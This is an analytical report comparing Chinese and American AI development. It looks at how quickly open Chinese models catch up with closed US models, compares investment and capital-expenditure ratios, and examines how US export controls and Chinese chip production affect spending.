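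In the first era, labs focused on making models larger, and benchmarks tested simple word problems, short programs and general knowledge. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, and Meta's Llama 2, the first open model to approach the frontier, scored 39.9. Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B closed that gap in July 2024 with a score of 86. The study's text gives no catch-up time for this era, but OpenAI had released GPT-3.5 Turbo almost 17 months earlier.

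OpenAI began the second era in September 2024 with o1-preview, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The benchmarks now included competition mathematics and very specialised academic questions. DeepSeek's R1 started 12.1 points behind, and an updated version closed the gap in May 2025.

The third era, that of agents, began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Cloutier and colleagues tested models from this era on long tasks in software engineering, web research and office work.

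| Era | Closed model | Open model that caught up | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era, but that the gap reopens each time. An American company makes a research advance, trains a model with it and takes the lead. Other developers then work out what it did, build their own version and catch up. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview only seven weeks after Llama 3.1 405B closed the first gap. If this account is right, a small gap late in an era is a poor predictor of the next gap, because the leader may already be working on a different kind of model.

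The halving in this account is much less certain than the copying, which is well supported. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that several developers produced reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with several times less training compute.

Three eras give only two changes in catch-up time, and the second depends on where the agent era begins. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because experts generally regard it as the first reliable agent, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on their own benchmarks. If the agent era begins with GPT-5.2 instead, the catch-up time fell from 8.5 months to six, a drop of less than a third.

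The first change is little evidence about China, because the open models that followed GPT-3.5 Turbo were mostly Western, from Meta and Mistral. In the study's main Chinese result from that era, DeepSeek-V3 nearly matched GPT-4o in December 2024 (94.1 to 95.5), about seven and a half months after GPT-4o's release. If that were China's first catch-up time, the sequence would be 7.5, 8.5 and then 4.8 to 6 months. The comparison isn't strictly fair, since GPT-4o came at the end of its era, but it shows how much the trend depends on which models the analyst compares.

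The result also depends on which open models the study included. Llama 3.1 405B scored ten points above GPT-3.5 Turbo, so an open model the study left out could have passed GPT-3.5 Turbo earlier. That would shorten the first catch-up time and weaken the pattern.

Faster American releases may also explain part of the fall in catch-up times. Frontier models came out every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 in the second and every 51 in the third. Dividing the catch-up times by these intervals shows that open models took 2.4, 2.2 and 2.9 American releases to catch up, although a release in 2026 may be a smaller step than one in 2023.

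Another halving would cut the catch-up time to about 2.4 months, which would be hard to achieve. Epoch AI notes that even a company that understood a new method immediately might still need three months to train a model with it.

Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the study's agent benchmarks, which would mean that the gap had closed completely by August 2026. The researchers don't take this result at face value, and they still preferred Fable for their own work. They attribute the discrepancy partly to Anthropic's better products and partly to how easily developers can train for public benchmarks.

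### Where the trend lines lead

In July 2026 scaling01 extended the trends on both of the main indices, with opposite results. On ECI the Chinese line never crosses the American one. The trends for individual companies show why, at least at the top. Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year, or 18.1 if its restricted model Mythos Preview is left out. Z.ai was gaining 16.2, OpenAI 14.3 and Moonshot 13.8. At those rates Z.ai would slowly gain on OpenAI but fall two to nine points further behind Anthropic every year.

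On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 projects that the Chinese line will cross the American one in 2027, but gives the date as late 2027 in one place and early 2027 in another. scaling01 also expects Moonshot to pass Anthropic in February 2027. Google was already behind the Chinese leaders on this index.

Part of the convergence could come from the index's ceiling of 100, because the leader slows first as it nears the top. scaling01 checked this by stretching the scale to remove the ceiling, and found that Moonshot and Z.ai had still improved faster at their peak than the American companies. Other possible reasons are that following is easier than leading and that developers can easily train for the skills this index tests. scaling01 acknowledges looking only at the two fastest-improving Chinese companies, which may have been lucky.

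The crossing date is unreliable because Artificial Analysis has since revised the index and Doubleword's similar projection for December 2026 has already failed. Claude Fable 5.2's record ECI score in November is also evidence against a closing gap.

Other evidence suggests the gap is narrowing, though. China Daily reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's percentage gap fell from 15% early in 2026 to about 9% in May and about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The Artificial Analysis trend points in the same direction. NDTV also presented the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity results as a sign that Chinese models were catching up faster. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reached the opposite conclusion based on CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, although CAISI's next estimate of the lag was shorter.

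Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that the gap had changed little and was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because Chinese companies would struggle to get enough chips. It was less sure about the longer term. AI that speeds up AI research could widen the gap, since the companies with the most computing power could run more copies of the best models.

There is fairly good evidence that China's lag in programming and agentic work has shortened since 2025, but no comparable evidence that its lag in general capability has.

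### What could change the gap in 2027

The outlook for Chinese developers worsened in late November 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that the lag could be as long as nine months, and blamed export controls, immature Chinese chip software and the crackdown on distillation.

Reuters had reported specific delays the day before, in a story carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about three trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. One anonymous source partly blamed better safeguards against distillation, and said a US rule in force since 19 November could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres.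 Moonshot expected the interval between its major models to grow from six months to at least a year if it lost all its overseas computing. Constantin (2026) calculates in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Kimi K4 would then arrive around mid-2027.

Delays of this size are enough to produce a nine-month lag. A finished Chinese model that would have been six months behind if released in November will be nine months behind if its developer releases it unchanged in February. But Z.ai and Moonshot could both be late without lengthening the national lag if Alibaba or another competitor releases something as good on time. Z.ai and Moonshot are also looking for ways around the restrictions. Constantin reports that Moonshot is trying to rent more computing power in Europe and that Z.ai has partly switched on a data centre with Chinese chips.

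Anthropic is also delaying its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would wait at least six more weeks, until January, to begin the model's initial training. This can't affect the backward-looking gap until Chinese models reach that model's level. Suppose Anthropic would have released it in mid-June 2027 but instead releases it at the end of July. A Chinese model that matched it at the end of 2027 would be five months behind instead of six and a half. If OpenAI or Google had reached that level by mid-June anyway, the delay would not change the gap.

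*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that, in a longer American slowdown, the present lag would matter less than how much of China's progress depends on the United States. It separates homegrown sources of Chinese capability, such as domestic talent, data and chips, from American ones, including smuggled chips, distillation and the use of American models in research. If American companies slowed down, the homegrown part of China's progress could continue, but the American part would probably slow too. *America First*, an essay on Substack, makes a similar argument about open models outside the United States. To the extent that these arguments are right, a six-week American delay would let China catch up by less than six weeks.

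## How much less does China invest?

AI companies in the United States received 23 times as much private investment in 2025 as those in China. The gap in capital expenditure is much smaller, with the largest American technology companies spending about five to seven times as much as their Chinese counterparts in 2026. Adding Chinese state money lowers the ratio to between three and five to one on the most inclusive counts, although the data on state spending are poor.

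### Money from private investors

The most widely quoted comparison comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The figures come from Quid, an investment database firm, and cover only AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. They exclude government funding, as well as takeovers, minority stake purchases and public share offerings, which Quid records separately.

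The count also omits what companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Google spend on their own AI. The omission distorts the Chinese figure more, because two of the three leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, are startups that rely heavily on investors. One OpenAI funding round in 2025 raised $40 billion, more than three times China's entire total.

Counting only venture capital makes the gap look even wider. CICC, a state-backed Chinese investment bank, put venture capital investment in 2025 at $175 billion in the United States and $6 billion in China, or 29 to 1, according to The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power*. CICC used data from PitchBook and FactSet instead of Quid. Because the Chinese total is so small, a few deals can change the ratio a lot. If PitchBook had missed $2 billion of Chinese investment, for example, the true ratio would be 22 to 1.

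The gap in private investment may have narrowed in 2026. Lee reports in *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* that China's AI startups raised over 110 billion yuan (about $16.2 billion) in the first quarter, more than Stanford HAI counted for all of 2025. In the same quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $172 billion, almost 11 times as much, and AI startups worldwide raised $255.5 billion, almost 16 times as much. American startups therefore probably raised between 11 and 16 times as much as Chinese ones, although the Chinese and global figures come from different datasets.

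### Is China unusually low, or America unusually high?

Europe is a useful comparison because it also has a large, rich economy and few frontier developers. Its AI companies received $20.9 billion in private investment in 2025, more than China's but only a fourteenth of the American total.

America is the exception in private AI investment. China received about a fifth of the total outside the United States, which is roughly its share of the world economy outside the United States. The ratio of American to Chinese investment also nearly doubled in a year. Stanford HAI's growth rates imply that American companies received about $110 billion in 2024 and Chinese companies about $9.4 billion, a ratio of 12 to 1. The next year, American investment rose by 160% and Chinese investment by 32%.

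But China's total is also low for a country with the world's second-best AI models. It was only about twice the United Kingdom's $5.9 billion, although China's economy is about five times as large. If Chinese companies had attracted as much investment relative to GDP as British ones did, they would have received around $30 billion, and the American lead would have been about 10 to 1.

Investment in China looks weakest in generative AI, which includes language models and image generators. Private investors put $163.6 billion into the field in the United States, $3.2 billion in Europe and $1.5 billion in China. The American total was 51 times Europe's and 111 times China's.

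The 111 to 1 ratio is the least useful guide to how much each country spends on building models, because so many of China's leading developers fund their own models. It does show that very little private investment went to independent Chinese developers in 2025. Excluding generative AI, the American lead in private investment falls to 11 to 1.

### Capital expenditure by large companies

Capital expenditure figures do include the large companies. *U.S. vs. China*, an article by the American investment firm Capital Group, estimates that big American technology companies will spend $791 billion in 2026 and Chinese ones $118 billion, a ratio of 6.7 to 1. In 2025 the ratio was 7.5 to 1, with totals of $425 billion and $57 billion. CICC estimated a lower ratio for 2025, about 6 to 1.

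Capital Group's figures include ByteDance's spending, which Capital Group took from Bloomberg's reporting because ByteDance is privately owned and doesn't publish accounts as Alibaba and Tencent do. The figures leave out spending by the government and by companies outside the group of large technology firms, such as specialist data-centre operators.

That omission probably makes China's total look too small. ByteDance uses about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity and leases most of it from other operators, according to ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026), citing SemiAnalysis research. The operators paid for those buildings, so the cost isn't part of ByteDance's capital expenditure. But American companies also lease data centres, so correcting only the Chinese figure would be unfair.

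In August 2025 Bank of America's analysts put all Chinese capital expenditure on AI at up to 700 billion yuan, or $98 billion, for that year. This is $41 billion more than Capital Group's figure, which covers only the large technology companies. Reuters' *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* compares the broader estimate with a forecast by the consultancy Bain that American spending would be about five times as high in each remaining year of the decade.

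### Third-quarter results and the latest plans

When companies publish their results, those figures are more reliable than these estimates. Fitzgerald (2026) calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720 to $740 billion over the whole year. Amazon alone plans to spend $220 billion, nearly twice Capital Group's estimate for all the large Chinese companies.

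Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) in the same quarter, 60% more than a year earlier, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). The company attributed part of the increase to higher prices for chip components, so its computing capacity grew by less than its spending. It had spent more in the previous quarter, 67.8 billion yuan. Alibaba spent 118 billion yuan over the two quarters, about as much as its results for September 2025 had reported for a full year of spending on AI and cloud infrastructure.

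Alibaba's long-term plans have become less certain. In November 2025, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called its plan to invest 380 billion yuan over three years a bit conservative (Yicai Global, *Alibaba’s Quarterly Profit Halves on Heavy AI Investment, Consumer Subsidies*). A year later, he told investors that Alibaba might lower both its long-term target for computing capacity and its total investment plan because governments were changing their policies on computing power (饶 (2026), *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). He still expected spending to peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028, so a cut would probably have most effect after that.

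Tencent's capital expenditure overtook Alibaba's in the third quarter. It rose by 527% to 81.4 billion yuan, and management expects spending to stay near its peak through 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). The percentage is so large partly because Tencent had spent unusually little a year earlier. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains* put its spending in that quarter at 13 billion yuan, after a 24% fall. Spending over the first nine months of the year is a fairer guide, and it rose by 179% to 166.2 billion yuan, according to 东方财富网's *资本开支814亿、同比增527%* (2026).

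Tencent also made large advance payments for computing power, which don't count as capital expenditure. 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026) calculates them at about 86 billion yuan for the third quarter. That is more than Tencent's capital expenditure, which therefore leaves out more than half of what the company committed to infrastructure that quarter. Tencent has signed long-term contracts, so some of this money may be for computing it will use in later years.

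In the third quarter, the four American companies spent about 11 times as much as Alibaba and Tencent combined, down from about 18 times a year earlier. The dollar gap still widened, from about $108 billion to about $190 billion, because the American companies started from a much higher level.

ByteDance's spending is the largest uncertainty. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported in May that the company had increased its budget for the year. By September it was considering spending as much as $70 billion, more than double its 2025 total, according to 钛媒体's *字节跳动将获得约296亿美元银团贷款*. ByteDance had not commented on the report.

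These figures allow a rough update of Capital Group's ratio. Lee gives combined first-quarter capital expenditure of 64.7 billion yuan for Alibaba, Tencent and the search company Baidu. Adding Alibaba's and Tencent's spending in the next two quarters brings the nine-month total to about 317 billion yuan. If those two companies spend as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, the full-year total will be about 449 billion yuan, or $67 billion at 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

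The midpoint of the American companies' guidance is $730 billion. If ByteDance spends the full $70 billion, the Chinese total is $137 billion and the ratio is 5.3 to 1. If it spends only $35 billion, roughly the most it could have spent in 2025, the ratio is 7.2 to 1. Leaving ByteDance out would raise the ratio to almost 11 to 1. Capital Group's ratio of 6.7 to 1 falls between the two estimates that include ByteDance, but it dates from July, before the $70 billion plan was reported, and may now be somewhat too high.

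### Spending unrelated to AI, and differences in prices

Not all capital expenditure is for AI. Amazon's includes warehouses and delivery equipment. Tencent's includes land-use rights, office parks and intellectual property, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯：第三季度资本开支达814.33亿元* (2026). Neither company's total shows how much went to AI, so it is hard to tell whether excluding other spending would raise or lower the ratio. AI probably accounts for most of the recent growth on both sides, since the companies attribute their higher spending mainly to computing.

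A dollar also buys different amounts in the two countries. Capital Group mentions China's inexpensive labour and power, which make it cheaper to build and run a data centre. But Reuters points out that Chinese companies rely more on domestic chips, which are less powerful, so they have to buy more of them to do the same work.

These effects could largely cancel out. Suppose China spent a third of its $118 billion on construction and other things that cost half as much as in America, and the rest on chips that delivered half as much computing per dollar. The first portion, about $39 billion, would buy what $79 billion buys in America, and the other $79 billion would buy what $39 billion does. The total would still be worth $118 billion, so the ratio would stay at 6.7 to 1. The real proportions are unknown, but since chips are a large part of the cost, converting yuan into dollars probably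 doesn't exaggerate the gap by much.

### How much does state money add?

Chinese government guidance funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to Stanford HAI. Spread evenly over those 24 years, that is $7.7 billion a year. Adding this to China's private investment in 2025 lowers the ratio of American to Chinese investment from 23 to 14. If the funds had spent all of the money in the last ten of those years, the average would be $18.4 billion a year and the ratio about 9. Adding the whole $184 billion to 2025 would lower the ratio to 1.5, but it would be wrong to count 24 years of state funding as one year's investment.

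Guidance-fund money matters more over a longer period. From 2013 to 2024, private investors put about $471 billion into American AI companies and $119 billion into Chinese ones, a ratio of 3.9 to 1. Adding all the guidance-fund money to the Chinese side lowers the ratio to 1.6 to 1. This comparison favors China, because some of the state money dates from before 2013 and many of the companies that received it can't have been building large language models, which hardly existed for most of the period. Still, it suggests that most of today's large gap in outside funding is recent.

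The newer national AI fund is much smaller. China launched it in 2025 with 60 billion yuan, or about $9 billion. Even if the fund invested everything in one year, it would only lower the 2025 ratio for private investment from 23:1 to 13:1. Spread over five years, it would add $1.8 billion a year and lower the ratio to 20:1. China also announced a $138 billion state venture fund in 2025, but that fund invests in other technologies too, and nobody has published AI's share.

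A data-centre programme could make a bigger difference. Lee reports that the authorities were considering investing around 2 trillion yuan over five years in a national network of AI data centres, though the details were not settled. That is about $60 billion a year, roughly half of the $118 billion that Capital Group expects China's large technology companies to spend in 2026. If all of it were additional spending, the ratio for capital expenditure would fall from 6.7 to about 4.5. It would fall less if the programme included data centres that companies already planned to build.

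The American government also spends money on AI, but too little to change the ratio noticeably. Lee cites a Brookings figure of about $7.2 billion for federal AI contracts up to March 2026, less than 1% of what the large technology companies expect to spend that year alone.

CICC estimates combined private and state AI investment at $563 billion for the United States and $165 billion for China, or 3.4 to 1. This is the most inclusive estimate, but CICC says only that it covers "recent years." CICC also says Chinese AI investment focuses on underlying technologies such as advanced semiconductors, so the Chinese total may include chip development that the other counts leave out.

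Capital expenditure is a better guide to the lag between models than private investment, because it covers much of the computing behind both countries' models, including what startups rent from the large companies. The dollar amounts below are in billions.

| What is counted | Period | United States | China | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in generative AI | 2025 | 163.6 | 1.5 | 111 to 1 | Stanford HAI |
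| Venture capital in AI | 2025 | 175 | 6 | 29 to 1 | CICC, via The Star |
| Private AI investment | 2025 | 285.9 | 12.4 | 23 to 1 | Stanford HAI |
| The same, plus the yearly average from guidance funds | 2025 | 285.9 | 20.1 | 14 to 1 | Calculation from Stanford HAI |
| Private AI investment | 2013 to 2025 | 757.3 | 131.8 | 5.7 to 1 | Stanford HAI |
| Capital expenditure of large technology companies | 2025 | 425 | 57 | 7.5 to 1 | Capital Group |
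| Capital expenditure of large technology companies | 2026 (July estimate) | 791 | 118 | 6.7 to 1 | Capital Group |
| The same, updated with third-quarter results | 2026 | 730 | 102 to 137 | 5.3 to 7.2 to 1 | Calculation from company figures and reports on ByteDance |
| Capital Group's estimate plus the proposed state data centres | One year | 791 | 178 | About 4.5 to 1 | Calculation from Capital Group and Lee |
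| Private and state spending together | "Recent years" | 563 | 165 | 3.4 to 1 | CICC, via The Star |

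## Do chip restrictions keep Chinese spending down?

Chip restrictions have kept some Chinese spending down. Tencent missed its 2025 spending target and blamed a shortage of chips. But the restrictions probably account for only a small part of the spending gap, which was already wide in 2020, two years before the United States imposed them.

Chips are a large part of the cost of an AI data centre, so a company that can't get them has less to spend money on. It also has less reason to pay for buildings and power supplies that would stand idle. But restrictions can also raise spending, because a company limited to weaker chips has to buy more of them, and one that expects a ban may stock up beforehand.

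### What the United States restricts

In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, then sold slightly weaker versions in China. DeepSeek trained its R1 model mainly on one of these, the H800, according to *From Chips to LLMs* (Kumar and Sahu, 2026). New rules in October 2023 stopped those sales, and Nvidia designed an even weaker chip, the H20. The US government restricted H20 sales in April 2025 but agreed in July to let them resume.

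In December 2025 the US government approved sales to China of the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20 but two generations behind Nvidia's newest, Rubin. Chinese companies still can't legally buy Rubin chips or the generation in between, Blackwell. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, confirmed that the restrictions also cover Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that weak enforcement may have let some subsidiaries buy Blackwell chips without a licence for 18 months, although Trump officials dispute whether there was ever a gap in the rules.

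### Beijing's resistance to the H200

In the first half of 2026, the main obstacle to H200 sales was the Chinese government. In January it ordered a block on imports and told companies not to buy the chip unless necessary. Liu reports in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* that the government also gave DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent conditional approval to buy some. But on 22 April the US commerce secretary said that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China.

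Beijing had to choose between letting its AI developers buy the chips they needed and preserving demand for its own chipmakers. By July it was preparing to allow limited purchases to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", according to analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that exports had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). He had pressed staff to approve sales faster (The Information, *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200 chips (Reuters, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026).

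That is a small fraction of what Washington allows. Kumar and Sahu report that ten Chinese companies can buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or 750,000 in total. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, puts the limit at 100,000 each and adds that most of the chips must stay outside mainland China. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* specifies that they must stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them.

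If an H200 costs about $30,000, the full 750,000 would cost $22.5 billion, almost a fifth of what Capital Group expects China's large technology companies to spend in 2026. The 20,000 that ByteDance and Tencent received would cost $0.6 billion. Companies that couldn't get H200s may have bought Chinese chips instead, so the difference may overstate the lost spending. But Beijing's policy, rather than Washington's, caused much of any loss.

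### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without owning them. Until November 2026, US rules restricted sales of the chips to Chinese companies but let them rent computing power from data centres in countries such as Malaysia. In November 2025, Tencent was using Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips overseas, while chip supply limited its growth in mainland China, according to Yicai Global.

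BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the US rule that may delay the next models from Z.ai and Moonshot, took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already do so have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case. The rule exempts recommendation systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is an American company.

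The threshold for a "significant" amount is low. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) puts it at 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure of total processing power. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold, while the largest AI data centres have hundreds of thousands of chips.

The rule will make it harder for Chinese companies to train models abroad, but it could raise or lower their capital expenditure. Rent paid to a foreign data centre doesn't count as capital expenditure, so a company that spends the money on Chinese chips instead will report a higher figure. If it can't find suitable chips, it may not spend the money at all. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in November that advanced computing was now scarcer abroad, whether companies rented it or built it themselves, and that Tencent's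 next model might take longer as a result (第一财经's *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026)).

Smuggling is another way around the controls. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of Nvidia-powered servers to China. That amount would be about 4% of Capital Group's figure for Chinese capital expenditure in 2025, though nobody knows how much other smuggling there is.

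### Why Chinese chips have not filled the gap

Chinese chips made up about 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, and about half of those came from Huawei, according to Chan. Before 2023, Nvidia held at least 90% of the market. Chinese chipmakers have won many customers, but they still can't produce enough to replace the chips that the controls keep out.

Chan expected Huawei to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026 and another Chinese company, Cambricon, to deliver 500,000 AI chips. Kumar and Sahu estimate that a Blackwell chip has about three times the processing power of an Ascend 950. If Cambricon's chips are as good as Huawei's, the two companies' expected output for the year would match about 417,000 Blackwells in processing power. One American data centre, xAI's Colossus 2, has about 555,000 Blackwells.

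Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power are rough and quickly go out of date. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters Epoch had identified, and China had about 15%. Those clusters made up only 10% to 20% of the world total. China's share is unlikely to have risen much since, because the large American companies are still spending several times as much as their Chinese counterparts. The figures are also based on where the chips are located, so China's share excludes computing power that its companies rent abroad.

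Manufacturing is the main bottleneck. Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon wafers with light, and the finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which the Dutch company ASML can't sell to China. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, has to use older machines and print each layer in several passes, which adds cost and causes more defects. According to Kumar and Sahu, only about 20% of the chips made with its most advanced process work. Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst, told Liu that AI developers who turn to Chinese chipmakers "can't get the volume".

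Chinese manufacturers aim to increase advanced chip production fivefold within one to two years, according to Chan. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, but commercial use is probably years away.

Memory is another constraint. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to supply them with data fast enough, and the US restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Chan expects Chinese AI chips to remain well behind Nvidia's in both the amount and speed of their memory.

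Software also makes it hard to switch from Nvidia's chips. Developers have written most AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and need time to adapt it to other chips. Huawei has made the Ascend 950PR more compatible with CUDA, which should help. Very large models also have to run across many chips that constantly exchange data, and Kumar and Sahu report that the chips can spend up to half their time doing so. Chinese clusters have slower connections between chips, so doubling the number of chips less than doubles the useful computing power, which makes each extra yuan spent on them less worthwhile.

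Even so, Lau thinks Chinese suppliers can provide all the chips needed to run finished models, because the models are efficient. In November 2026 James Mitchell, Tencent's strategy chief, said Chinese chips were running the company's efficient Hy4 Flash model well and producing far more output than the company had imagined a year earlier. So a company can keep spending on computing for its customers even when it can't get the best chips for training.

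### The money Tencent did not spend

Tencent provides the best direct evidence that chip supply has held back spending. In March 2025 it planned to spend a "low-teens percentage" of that year's revenue on capital expenditure (Fortune, 2025). It spent 79 billion yuan (Mo and Kim, 2026), only 10.5% of its revenue of 751.8 billion yuan (KrASIA, *Tencent beats Q4 expectations, but rising AI costs weigh on outlook*, 2026). If "low teens" meant 12% to 14%, Tencent spent 11 to 26 billion yuan (about $1.6 to $3.8 billion) less than planned.

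On Tencent's earnings call in November 2025, an analyst asked whether the company had cut its spending forecast because of chip supply, a new strategy or weaker expected demand. Management answered that it was "indeed a change in terms of the AI chip availability". Lau gave the same explanation in March 2026.

There is some reason for doubt, because management also said on the November call that Tencent had enough chips for its own use. The shortage affected its cloud business, which rents computing to other companies. Lau said cloud revenue would have grown faster with more chips (Mo and Goh, 2025, *China's Tencent says chip shortage curbs cloud growth despite strong Q3 results*). Tencent has an interest in blaming slow growth on a chip shortage, but the timing supports its explanation. Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, the month after Tencent set its target. It eased the restriction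 in July, but Beijing then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

Tencent's underspending was too small to change the national comparison much. Adding it to Capital Group's Chinese total for 2025 lowers the ratio of American to Chinese capital expenditure from 7.5 to between 7.0 and 7.3. If every large Chinese company had underspent by the same proportion, adding back the shortfalls would lower the ratio to between 5.6 and 6.5. But Tencent set its target when controls were already in force, so it might have planned to spend more without them.

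Tencent's spending over several years also shows that the controls don't impose a fixed limit.

| Period | Tencent's capital expenditure (billion yuan) | Change from a year earlier | Chip supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 24 | | H800 banned in October |
| 2024 | 77 | +221% | H20 still on sale |
| 2025 | 79 | +3% | H20 restricted in April, allowed again in July |
| January to September 2026 | 166.2 | +179% | Few H200s, better Chinese chips |

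Spending more than tripled in the first full year after the October 2023 rules. It barely grew in 2025, then rose sharply in 2026, although Tencent had received only about 10,000 H200s by August. Tencent's third-quarter spending was 26 billion yuan above the forecast cited in 东方财富网's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026).

Better Chinese chips probably explain part of the increase, since Mitchell said Tencent was steadily adding computing power from domestic suppliers. He had not seen the restrictions hurt the cloud business, a marked change from a year earlier. But higher prices caused some of the increase. Lau called equipment prices in 2026 and 2027 high and expected them to fall sharply by 2028.

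Alibaba could become a second example if it cuts its investment plan, a step its chief executive has linked to government policies on computing power.

### The argument that the controls are an excuse

Some Chinese commentators think the companies could have spent far more. *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants*, issue 323 of political scientist Jeff Ding's ChinAI newsletter, translates an article by the Jinduan Research Institute that calls the export controls an "excuse". According to Jinduan, Tencent spent a net 168.1 billion yuan on share buybacks, dividends and debt repayment in 2024, more than twice its capital expenditure. Jinduan concludes that the controls are only a small factor, citing DeepSeek's success as evidence.

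Ding warns that the article gives no sources for many of its claims. The article compares Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon with seven Chinese internet companies, and Ding finds it odd that these include the video app Kuaishou but not ByteDance, one of China's biggest spenders on AI.

The buybacks show that Tencent wasn't short of money. In the third quarter of 2025 it spent 19.2 billion yuan on its own shares and only 13 billion on capital expenditure. But a company that can't buy the chips it wants might well return the spare cash to shareholders, so the buybacks don't show whether Tencent was unable or unwilling to invest more. Counting debt repayment also inflates Jinduan's total, because a company has to repay its loans regardless of its AI plans.

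Jinduan's case is stronger for 2024 than for 2025, because Nvidia could legally sell the H20 in China throughout 2024. Even so, Tencent was hardly inactive that year, as its capital expenditure more than tripled. In March 2026 it signalled that it would buy back fewer shares and put more cash into AI, so it had had at least some choice between the two.

DeepSeek's success is weak evidence for Jinduan's view. It showed that a developer could build a good model with relatively few chips, but not that Chinese companies could have bought more of them.

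### Spending before the controls

The timing of the gap is better evidence against the chip explanation. According to Jinduan, the four American companies spent six times as much as the seven Chinese ones in 2020 and ten times as much in 2024. Chinese internet companies could still buy Nvidia's best chips in 2020, so the controls can't have caused that year's gap.

Chip restrictions could have caused the later widening of the spending gap. If the ratio of American to Chinese spending had stayed at six to one, the Chinese companies would have spent two-thirds more in 2024 than they did. But the widening can't all be due to the restrictions, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the month after the first ones, and that gave American companies a new reason to spend.

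Leaving out ByteDance may also have made the gap appear to widen more than it did. The four American companies spent roughly $230 billion in 2024, so Jinduan's ratio of ten implies about $23 billion for the seven Chinese ones. If ByteDance spent as much as Tencent that year, about $11 billion, including it would lower the ratio to about seven. It would also lower the 2020 ratio, but probably by less, because ByteDance was much smaller then. Capital Group, which includes ByteDance, puts the ratio at 7.5 for 2025 and 6.7 for 2026, not far above Jinduan's figure for 2020.

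The 2020 ratio comes from the same poorly sourced article, but readers can check it against the published accounts of all 11 companies. It also covers all capital expenditure, at a time when AI was a smaller part of the total. Chinese companies might have increased their AI spending faster than American ones if they had been free to buy any chip. But to close a six-to-one gap, they would have had to multiply their spending by six times as much as American companies did.

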